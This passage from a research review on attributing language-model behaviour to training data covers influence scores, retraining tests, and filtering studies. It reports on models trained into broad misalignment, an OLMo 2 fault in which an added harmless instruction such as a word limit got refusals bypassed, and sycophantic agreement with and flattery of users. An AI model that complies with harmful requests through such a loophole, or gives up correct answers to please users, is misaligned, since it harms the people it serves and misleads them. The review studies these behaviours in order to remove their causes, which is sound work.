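For the 400 documents on the logistic curve, each pair adds about 0.0007 percentage points to the predicted fall, one-fiftieth of what a single document's score adds. But 400 documents form 79,800 pairs, which together add 54 points. This raises the predicted fall from 14 points to 69, while the true fall is 96.

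For a classifier with two labels, where the target is the loss on test examples, Heo and colleagues proved that a pair's term is positive when the examples are similar and have the same label. Such examples are redundant, so adding the second reduces the loss by less than its own score predicts. The term is negative for similar examples with different labels, because together they mark the boundary between the classes. On three image datasets, the pairs of classes with the lowest average terms were visually similar, and the highest averages came from pairs of examples within one class.

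Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-9. Each group was one example and its nearest neighbors, as measured by the model's outputs. Each combination had 50 groups, most with 400 members. All the groups within a combination were the same size, so differences in size could not improve the rankings, as they may have done in the 2019 study.

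The plain sums ranked these groups well in some cases, but their correlation with retraining was close to zero in others. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either made little difference or reduced the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues' explanation is that a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as a group's weight changes, which makes a second-order expansion of that change unreliable.

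The two corrections address different errors, so neither can replace the other. In the toy model, the target is the mean itself, so its second derivative is zero. Heo and colleagues' term is therefore also zero, and the predicted fall stays at 0.9 instead of 9.

They also used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 examples, penalizing examples that resembled those already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.9 across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by plain influence scores. On a set of school math problems, models answered 53 percent correctly with the pairwise term, 47 percent with random selection and 19 percent with plain influence scores. Plain scores probably did so poorly because the top-scoring examples were so alike.

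These results show that interactions among documents matter in language models. They are weaker evidence about causes, because Heo and colleagues did not check their estimates by removing groups of documents from the language model's training data and measuring the effects. They also estimated effects on losses or the likelihood of reference answers, not on the rate of a behavior.

### Finding the group with the largest effect

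A researcher looking for the cause of a disposition usually has to find a group of documents to examine. The natural choice is the set of k documents whose removal would change the target most, but checking every set is impractical even for small datasets. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at a millionth of a second per set, testing all sets of 10 among 100 observations would take about 200 days, and testing all sets of 11 would take four and a half years.

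The usual shortcut for finding the most influential group of k documents is to take the k with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues proved that this can fail in linear regression even if every score equals the true leave-one-out effect. One reason is amplification, in which a cluster of similar data points has modest individual effects but a very large joint effect. The other is cancellation, in which removing a second document undoes part of the effect of removing the first. For example, removing one document might lower the rate of a behavior by 5 percentage points and removing another might lower it by 3, but removing both might lower it by only 4.

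An adaptive search handles cancellation better than a single ranking does. It removes the document with the highest score, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the adaptive search found groups with larger effects at every group size they tried.

But the adaptive search can't undo an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with a regression on five points. The search first removes the point with the largest individual effect. The best set of three to remove doesn't include that point, and none of the three looks as important alone, but together they account for the entire slope of the line. The search could miss redundant documents behind a disposition in the same way, because each has a score near zero as long as the others are present.

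For regressions with one coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact method that uses the ratio W/G. It starts with a guess, η, for the largest possible effect. Each observation's score is its pull plus η times its curvature, so observations with high curvature move up the ranking. The method selects the k observations with the highest scores, calculates their true joint effect, uses that as the new η, and repeats until the set stops changing. With a million observations and sets of 100,000, this took less than a fifth of a second.

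They applied it to seven randomized trials of small loans to poor households. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. In a trial from Mongolia, the adaptive search made a wrong choice when looking for the set whose removal would lower the estimate most, and it never recovered. The best set of a given size often did not contain the best smaller set, so a search that only adds members could not have found the best set at every size.

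The exact method depends on the ratio formula, which holds for a single regression coefficient and quantities that change in proportion to it. Neural networks have no such formula, so a researcher searching a language model's training data for the most influential group can find one with a large effect but cannot show that its effect is the largest of any group that size.

Hu and colleagues raise a related concern about the linear datamodeling score, a common measure of how well attribution methods work. It compares the results of retraining on subsets of the data with sums of individual scores. A method may do well on this measure because it fits the assumption that effects are additive, even if it misses the interactions that determine a particular group's effect.

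### How far pairwise terms reach

The main obstacle to scoring a large group is that Heo and colleagues' formula uses the slope and curvature of the target at the finished model, and removing many documents changes the model's parameters enough that both are different. The number of pairs is a smaller problem. The formula needs only the sum of the documents' parameter shifts, so the pairwise term for thousands of documents takes little more computation than for two.

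The logistic example shows how the error grows with the size of the group. The table gives the fall in the rate, in percentage points:

| Documents removed | True fall | Sum of scores | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| 400 | 96.4 | 14.1 | 68.6 |

The pairwise term always improves the prediction here. It removes most of the error for 50 documents, but for 200 documents the predicted fall is still less than half the true fall.

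For this curve, adding terms for groups of three, four and more documents brings the prediction toward the right answer only when the researcher removes 254 documents or fewer. Beyond that, adding more terms eventually makes the prediction worse, which is a general limit of such series. For all 400 documents, adding the term for triples raises the predicted fall to 203 points, although the rate cannot fall by more than 98.

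Greater redundancy also weakens the pairwise term. If the dataset had 600 of these documents instead of 400, the rate would be 99.97 percent and the curve would be flatter. The sum of the scores would predict a fall of 0.4 points from removing all 600, and adding the pairwise term would raise the prediction to 2.8, but the true fall would be 98. Adding the scores in log-odds would again give the exact answer, so in a case like this the choice of scale matters more than the pairwise term.

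Rescaling the scores does not help when a behavior has a sharp threshold, as when any 200 of the 400 stories are enough to produce it. A researcher could retrain the model leaving out each of the 79,800 pairs of stories in turn and never see the rate change, so pairwise terms would not reveal the threshold either.

Pairwise terms are therefore most useful for groups whose removal would change the model only slightly, such as a few dozen near-duplicates in a large dataset. When thousands of documents support a disposition, these terms can help a researcher choose which group to remove, but only retraining without that group can establish the size of its effect.

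## Testing the ranking by removing documents and retraining

Retraining a model once for every document takes far too much computation, but retraining it without a group of documents is often practical, especially for fine-tuning. The retraining test therefore checks a ranking by removing groups of documents. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring documents should make the behavior rarer than removing the same number of random documents.

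A thorough version of the test has six steps:

1. Score every training document for the behavior and rank them.
2. Remove the top share, such as 20 percent, and retrain from the same starting model with the same settings.
3. Repeat the retraining with several random seeds.
4. Remove equally many random documents and retrain.
5. Remove equally many documents chosen by a plain content classifier, which ranks documents by how harmful they look, and retrain.
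6. Remove the bottom share and retrain, which should leave the behavior more common than removing the top share does.

Each seed should have its own random set in step 4, because a single set could be unrepresentative. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does this for GPT-2, a small language model, by reshuffling the training text for each seed and removing the first 50 to 300 blocks.

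### Why the comparisons matter

Even removing documents at random can strengthen or weaken a behavior. In a test reported in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a full dataset raised its misalignment score by 0.13, while fine-tuning it on a random half raised the score by 0.21.

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) found that random removal had the opposite effect. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, removed half of the mixture in several ways, and retrained.

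| How they chose the 6,000 documents to remove | Risky advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained detector on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each document | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing the documents chosen by the influence function cut misalignment by 6.6 percentage points, or a third, but removing random documents cut it by 4.8 points. With 800 answers per condition, the 1.8-point difference is about one standard error, and that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The language model that read the documents did far better than the influence function.

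The table also shows why counting the bad documents a method finds can't replace retraining. The influence function found more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but removing the documents it selected and retraining left twice as much misalignment.

A researcher should also check that retraining has not damaged the model in general. Rosser and Lee found that filtering barely affected most of an assistant's everyday habits. One retrained model seemed to be an exception, but its scores on all the other habits also resembled those of a model without the fine-tuning.

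### Removing bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues made all of these comparisons in their study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. In one, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told that watching home renovation shows for six months will provide all the necessary expertise.

The researchers then tested the model on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to careers. These included questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and used another model, Qwen 3 32B, to rate whether they were aligned. It rated more than 95 percent of answers as aligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45 percent as misaligned afterwards.

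The researchers trained 12 models for each condition, one for each combination of four random initializations and three data orders. Their content classifier was WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests and responses.

| 20 percent of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | little change |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
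| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing a large group of documents can make the effect large enough to measure. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 percentage points, the difference between the means of two sets of 12 independent runs would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 5-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance.

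Several checks rule out simpler explanations. The result barely changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. It also held when they computed the scores from half of the test prompts and measured misalignment on all of them. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little. The pattern was similar for bad advice about cars and education.

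The test was difficult for WildGuard because it classified every example as unsafe, so the researchers had to rank examples by its confidence. They therefore repeated the test on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for the influence function. Yet removing 20 percent of the data by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the same amount by WildGuard's ranking.

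This result is compatible with Rosser and Lee's, in which reading the documents worked best. Rosser and Lee removed half of the data, which was enough to take out nearly all the bad advice. Paulo and colleagues removed 20 percent of a mixture that was 50 percent bad, so most of the bad advice remained whichever method they used, and it mattered which bad examples they removed.

### Training on one slice of the data

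Removing the lowest-scoring examples raised misalignment, which could suggest that those examples had been reducing it. Paulo and colleagues tested this by training only on selected subsets of the data.

Fine-tuning on 5 percent of the data, or 295 examples, produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent for one selection and only 20 percent for another. Even 20 percent is far above the rate before fine-tuning. A random 5 percent produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset, and adding more examples lowered the rate.

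They also sorted the data by score and split it into ten equal parts. Training on the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Across the parts in between, the rate generally fell as the score fell, with some reversals. The ranking was therefore informative about examples with middling scores as well as extreme ones.

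Training on only the lowest-scoring 20 percent of examples still misaligned the model, but it gave bad answers to career questions less often, slightly under 80 percent of the time compared with about 95 percent after training on all the data. Part of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore reflect how well the model learned the narrow task of giving bad career advice.

The low-scoring examples are best understood as weak causes of misalignment. Training an aligned model on them alone makes it more misaligned. In a dataset full of stronger examples, they take up training steps that would otherwise go to those stronger examples, so removing them raises the rate of misalignment. Whether a document increases or decreases misalignment can depend on the rest of the dataset.

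A few examples may have almost no effect if the model trains on them only once. One pass through 1 percent of the data, or 59 examples, takes only about four training steps at 16 examples per step, and it produced little misalignment whichever examples the researchers chose. When they repeated the examples to match the length of a full training run, the top-ranked 1 percent produced most of the usual misalignment, and the bottom-ranked 1 percent produced barely any.

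These experiments support a marginal claim about the highest-scoring group, since misalignment is less common without it. They do not support a but-for claim, because the model still gives misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time after the top 20 percent is removed. A random 5 percent of the bad advice is also enough to produce the disposition. The scores therefore measure how much examples contribute without identifying a set of documents necessary for the disposition.

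The test also measures only the combined effect of removing the whole slice. A top slice can include documents that have no effect on the disposition, such as a cake recipe, and retraining would give much the same result.

### The same examples in other models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training on bad advice misaligned all ten. In every model, removing the most influential 20 percent of the documents left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20 percent, though the gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo.

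The most influential examples differed between models. For advice about cars, the rank correlations between models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences between models.

Retraining showed that scores from Qwen and Llama models could identify examples that affected OLMo, but that OLMo's own scores generally worked better. Whether an example is a strong cause of misalignment therefore depends on the model. This makes it riskier to score a smaller or earlier model in place of the one that shows the behavior, as Grosse and colleagues had to do for the shutdown reply.

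### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Researchers chose the bad advice in these experiments because they knew it would cause misalignment. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, instead studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model. The model refused certain harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Across 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts, 7.63 percent were harmful. Before preference training, the model almost never complied.

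The preference training used DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them to decide which one in each pair OLMo 2 should prefer. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, using the model from before preference training:

- They built a direction for the behavior in much the same way as a persona vector, using harmful answers and refusals to 150 prompts that triggered the fault.
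- For each training pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one.
- A pair's score was the cosine between its difference and the behavior's direction.

Like Vector Filter and Projection Difference, this method measures resemblance. It is not an influence function and does not estimate what removing a training pair would do. The retraining test still works for any ranking, because the evidence comes from the retrained models.

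Xiao and Aranguri compared their score with a gradient method called LESS and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
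| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected by activation score cut the rate of harmful behavior by 63 percent, from 7.63 to 2.86 percent. That was 57 percent lower than the rate after removing the same number of pairs at random. Scores on tests of mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so the model had not simply become less capable.

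The differences among the three targeted methods are less certain. Their confidence intervals, about half a percentage point or less on either side, cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The random removals suggest that training runs vary by more than these intervals, since the rate rose from 6.78 to 8.18 percent and then fell to 6.67 as more pairs were removed. A fall from about 7 to 3 percent is much larger than this variation, but the gap between 2.86 and 3.61 percent is within it.

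The toxicity rating did best when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, less than 1 percent of the data. This makes sense for a fault that anyone can see by reading the pairs, where the wrong answer was preferred. A content classifier would be less useful if the responsible documents looked harmless.

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful rate further, to 1.66 percent, a cut of 78 percent. Swapping the answers in random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96 percent, so part of the improvement did not depend on the ranking.

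The largest reduction, 85 percent, came from removing every pair with an answer from any of four language models identified from the rankings. This removed at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri report no comparison with a random removal of that size. The result is good evidence about how to clean the dataset, but weaker evidence that those four models were the main source of the fault.

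### Rewriting responses instead of removing them

The larger effect of swapping answers suggests that changing the content of high-scoring documents may affect a model's behavior more than removing them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They fine-tuned four models on the same 64,000 examples and scored each example by its influence on the log-probability of 300 sample abstentions. They then took the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples and, for each group separately, did one of the following before retraining:

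- delete the examples;
- double their weight in training;
- keep the questions but replace the responses with abstentions;
- keep the questions but replace the responses with statements of willingness to comply.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Larger weights and larger groups did not make the effects more consistent. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained when the rewritten responses were abstentions.

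| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing responses with statements of willingness to comply reduced abstention. Both kinds of rewriting had larger effects as the number of examples grew from 800 to 3,200. The models also became somewhat more likely to abstain on answerable questions, but abstention increased most on the kinds of unanswerable question in the target.

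An influence score describes only part of what rewriting does. Rewriting removes an example z and adds a new one, z′, with the same question and a different response. To first order, the predicted change in the target is

(I_f(z′) − I_f(z)) / N

Luo and colleagues ranked examples by I_f(z) alone. Low-scoring examples have negative I_f(z), so replacing their responses should help both by removing the old responses and by adding the new ones. This may be why rewriting low-scoring examples worked best in three of the four models.

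For a high-scoring example, the same formula predicts that removing the old response hurts. Rewriting those examples still worked better than rewriting random ones, so the new responses must have had an especially large effect on those questions. This is probably because both ends of the ranking contained many questions that are hard or impossible to answer. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Teaching a model to abstain on a question like that probably affects abstention more than teaching it not to give a recipe.

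The ranking was therefore good at finding examples where new responses would have a large effect, but this does not show that the original responses caused the model's existing behavior. In the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, ranking examples by the size of their scores and ignoring the sign was also among the best ways to choose examples for rewriting, even though the sign should distinguish documents that encourage abstention from those that discourage it.

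The contrast was similar for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, but the ranking's advantage varied between tests. With the original data, the model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-ranked examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, the scores were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35, so most of the effect there came from the new responses and very little from the choice of examples.

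The deleted examples may still have influenced the model, even though deleting them had weak effects. A small effect would have been much easier to miss in the abstention study, where Luo and colleagues usually deleted 2.5 percent of a varied dataset in which many other examples could teach the same behavior. Paulo and colleagues deleted 20 percent of a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, and averaged their results over 12 runs.

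### One document, several effects

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem with obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argue that a claim about how many deaths obesity causes has no clear meaning until someone specifies the intervention, because losing weight through exercise could affect mortality differently than losing it through liposuction. *Causality and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* describes and criticizes their position. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a general form of this rule, that a variable is suitable for causal study only if researchers have well-defined interventions on it.

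In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal inference, rejects the conclusion about obesity. He holds that a cause can have a definite effect even if every practical way of changing it has side effects.

Researchers can easily specify how they intervene on training documents, and their choice affects the result. In the abstention study, the same 1,600 examples can look unimportant when they are deleted but important when they are rewritten. Deletion is the relevant test of what gave a model its existing disposition, but rewriting can be more useful to a developer who wants the next model to behave differently.

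## Recognizing a cause spread across the whole dataset

Filtering training data by influence score made models trained on bad career advice less misaligned, and filtering by activations made OLMo 2 less likely to comply with harmful requests. For some other behaviors, removing the top-ranked quarter of the training data had no more effect than removing a random quarter. One possible reason is that the cause is distributed, with a large share of the documents each contributing a little.

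### How concentrated the scores are

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences by their influence on a completion and found that the highest scores approximately followed a power law, in which the score at rank k is proportional to 1/kᵃ for some exponent a. A few sequences scored far above the rest, but no small group accounted for a completion. The researchers concluded that models learn typical completions from many training examples together. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also reported power laws, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In the larger model, scores varied less in size for reasoning questions than for factual ones.

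The exponent of a power law determines how concentrated it is. Among a million documents, the top thousand account for 52 percent of the total score if scores fall as 1/k, where k is a document's rank, but only 3 percent if they fall as 1/√k. These shares can mislead because they count only positive scores, and documents with negative scores may cancel much of that influence.

The distribution of influence scores also can't show how many documents caused a disposition. Redundant documents can each score close to zero, so even when only a few documents score high, thousands of low-scoring ones might also matter, and finding them requires retraining the model.

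### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a distributed cause. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong."

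OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12.5 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after preference training with DPO. The rate barely changed during the final stage, reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from preference training.

The preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

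Only those conversations could contain the exact pattern in the test. Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. The data could still have rewarded agreement more generally, so they had a language model rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position, from 0 to 1. Preferred answers averaged 0.501 and rejected answers 0.511. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred answer 10.6 percent of the time. A person reading the data would have expected training on it to make the model less sycophantic.

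Blank and colleagues then filtered the data with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, which had cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63 percent. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

They also tried to find the pairs that encouraged sycophancy most and train only on those. They chose the pairs with logit-linear selection, which measures how much an instruction to the model, here to yield to social pressure, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than a random 25,000. With settings from the method's original paper, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. Training on pairs selected from a different preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, did increase sycophancy, so the method can find such pairs in some data.

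Random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models produced the following rates:

| Pairs used for training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

A random 75,000 of these pairs, less than 30 percent of Dolci, produced about as much sycophancy as the whole dataset. Among the Qwen pairs, the number the model trained on seems to have mattered much more than which ones they were. A developer still couldn't delete just any 70 percent of Dolci without effect, because training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 alone produced a sycophancy rate of only 21.1 percent.

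### Changing the model that wrote the answers

Swapping the roles of the two Qwen models had a far larger effect than filtering. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-32B the rejected ones, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 0.6 percent. With the original roles, it was 38.1 percent (the paper's main text gives 35 percent).

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. DPO trains a model as if each answer y had the reward

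r(y) = β ln(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model before preference training, and β controls how strongly the preferences change the model. If a model C writes every preferred answer and a model R every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This is high for any text that C is more likely than R to write. The student therefore learns to write more like C and less like R, and this change can generalize to situations that never appear in the data.

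Blank and colleagues approximated this reward for sycophancy as ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement. They trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the log-ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows four pairs of teachers in both roles. Before preference training, the student's sycophancy rate was 12.5 percent and its accuracy on the full question set was 56.3 percent.

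| Preferred answers (teacher's rate) | Rejected answers (teacher's rate) | Student's sycophancy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 55.2% |
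| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% | 53.7% |

The contrast between the teachers mattered more than how sycophantic the preferred teacher was. Llama 3.1 8B was over three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, but its student was less sycophantic than Qwen's, because the model that wrote the rejected answers was fairly sycophantic too. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the sycophancy rate much less than DPO did, to 21.3 percent. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

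The teacher's size is a possible alternative explanation, since larger models often write better answers and are often more sycophantic. The OLMo 2 results are evidence against it, because the smaller teacher was more sycophantic and the student's rate rose when that teacher wrote the preferred answers. The last two rows fit the size explanation better, because using Qwen3-14B for the preferred answers roughly doubled the student's rate, even though Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B. Some other difference between the two Qwen models must have mattered as well.

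The drop to 0.6 percent also came with a large loss of accuracy, partly because the student often failed to give a readable answer in the space allowed. The Llama swap is cleaner evidence because it cut sycophancy by more than half with only a small loss of accuracy.

The range of prompts also matters. Blank and colleagues tried six further objections that named a specific wrong answer, such as "No, the answer is B." OLMo 3 gave in to these 97.5 percent of the time before preference training and 96.7 percent afterwards, so there was almost no room for an increase. Even the student with a rate of 0.6 percent on the main test gave in to them 81.7 percent of the time.

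An experiment on Tülu 3 8B, a model built on Llama, supports the main result. The model's original preference training slightly reduced sycophantic agreement, from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write the answers, the rate after training was 27.0 percent. This is good evidence that the choice of teachers caused the increase, although the researchers tested only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. A developer could change the disposition by changing how the dataset was made, but no one has found a small set of pairs that causes it.

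### Agreement that a reader can find

Human preferences are another suspected source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness.

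The pressure to agree was also concentrated in particular datasets and kinds of conversation. For valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer could therefore look for the problem in specific parts of the data and rebalance those.

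This doesn't conflict with the findings about OLMo 3, because humans chose the preferred answers in these datasets, while the labels in Dolci mostly depended on which model had written the answer. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the human preferences, so they measured what the data appears to reward, not what a model would learn from it. In Dolci, a similar reading of the answers pointed in the wrong direction. The human datasets could likewise contain a second, less visible source of sycophancy.

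The experiments in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also mostly used Dolci, with Llama models. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining AI models, expected DPO to increase sycophancy but found almost no overall change. The exception was that the trained model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire could not fully remove this habit by changing the data or training. Flattering someone is a different behavior from abandoning a correct answer, so both results could be right.

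Goodfire also traced a loss of refusals to identifiable groups of pairs in Dolci. Many of these pairs used fiction to justify a harmful request. Models trained on the corrected data still refused harmful requests. The same dataset can therefore contain a fairly concentrated cause of one disposition and a cause of another that is spread across the whole dataset.

### Everyday habits that survived filtering

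Rosser and Lee tested seven habits that OLMo 3 7B showed more often after supervised fine-tuning:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

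To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the full fine-tuning data. They ranked the examples for each habit with the same four methods they had used on risky financial advice: an influence function, activations, a trained detector and a language model. They then removed the top-ranked 10 or 25 percent and retrained.

Except for refusal, none of the methods generally did better than removing random examples. This is especially surprising for validating feelings, because only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10 percent did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. For presenting both sides, the researchers also removed increasing shares of the data, and the habit declined at about the same pace whether the language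 model chose the examples or they were picked at random.

Rosser and Lee next trained on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits still appeared. The habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

They also tried editing the data instead of filtering it. They deleted the markers for bold text from the training examples, but the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

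Rosser and Lee's results call for caution because their training run was much smaller than the one OLMo 3's developers used, and only 49 percent of their model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98 percent for the published model. The result for bold text is also unsettled. A commenter on the study reported a quick replication in which removing bold text from the right examples did reduce the habit. The commenter found bold in 69 percent of the starting model's answers, compared with 29 percent in the original study, possibly because the questions differed, and warned that the replication could contain errors too.

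### Three explanations for failed filtering

If filtering out the highest-ranked documents doesn't remove the disposition, the remaining documents may have the same effect as the ones removed. The model may also have acquired the disposition in an earlier stage of training, or the ranking may have missed the responsible documents.

| Explanation | Experiments | Results that support it |
|---|---|---|
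| Redundant documents | Remove growing shares of the data, by rank and at random; train on separate slices | The behavior survives large removals, and several slices each produce it |
| Disposition acquired earlier | Test the model from before this stage; repeat the stage with data from another source | The earlier model already shows the behavior, and unrelated data brings it out |
| Poor ranking | Plant a known cause and rank the data again; add the top-ranked documents to data that does not produce the behavior | The method misses the planted cause, or its top documents do no more than random ones |

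More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, if documents are so redundant that removing any one has almost no effect, their true scores are all close to zero, and small errors can determine the ranking.

**Random-removal curves.** Suppose 100,000 documents together raise the rate of a behavior from 0 to 40 percent. If 1,000 of them cause the whole increase in equal shares, removing a random 10,000 documents lowers the rate to about 36 percent, while removing those 1,000 lowers it to 0. If all 100,000 contribute equally, removing any 10,000 lowers it to 36 percent. If any 20,000 are enough to produce the full increase, removing any 10,000 leaves the rate at 40 percent.

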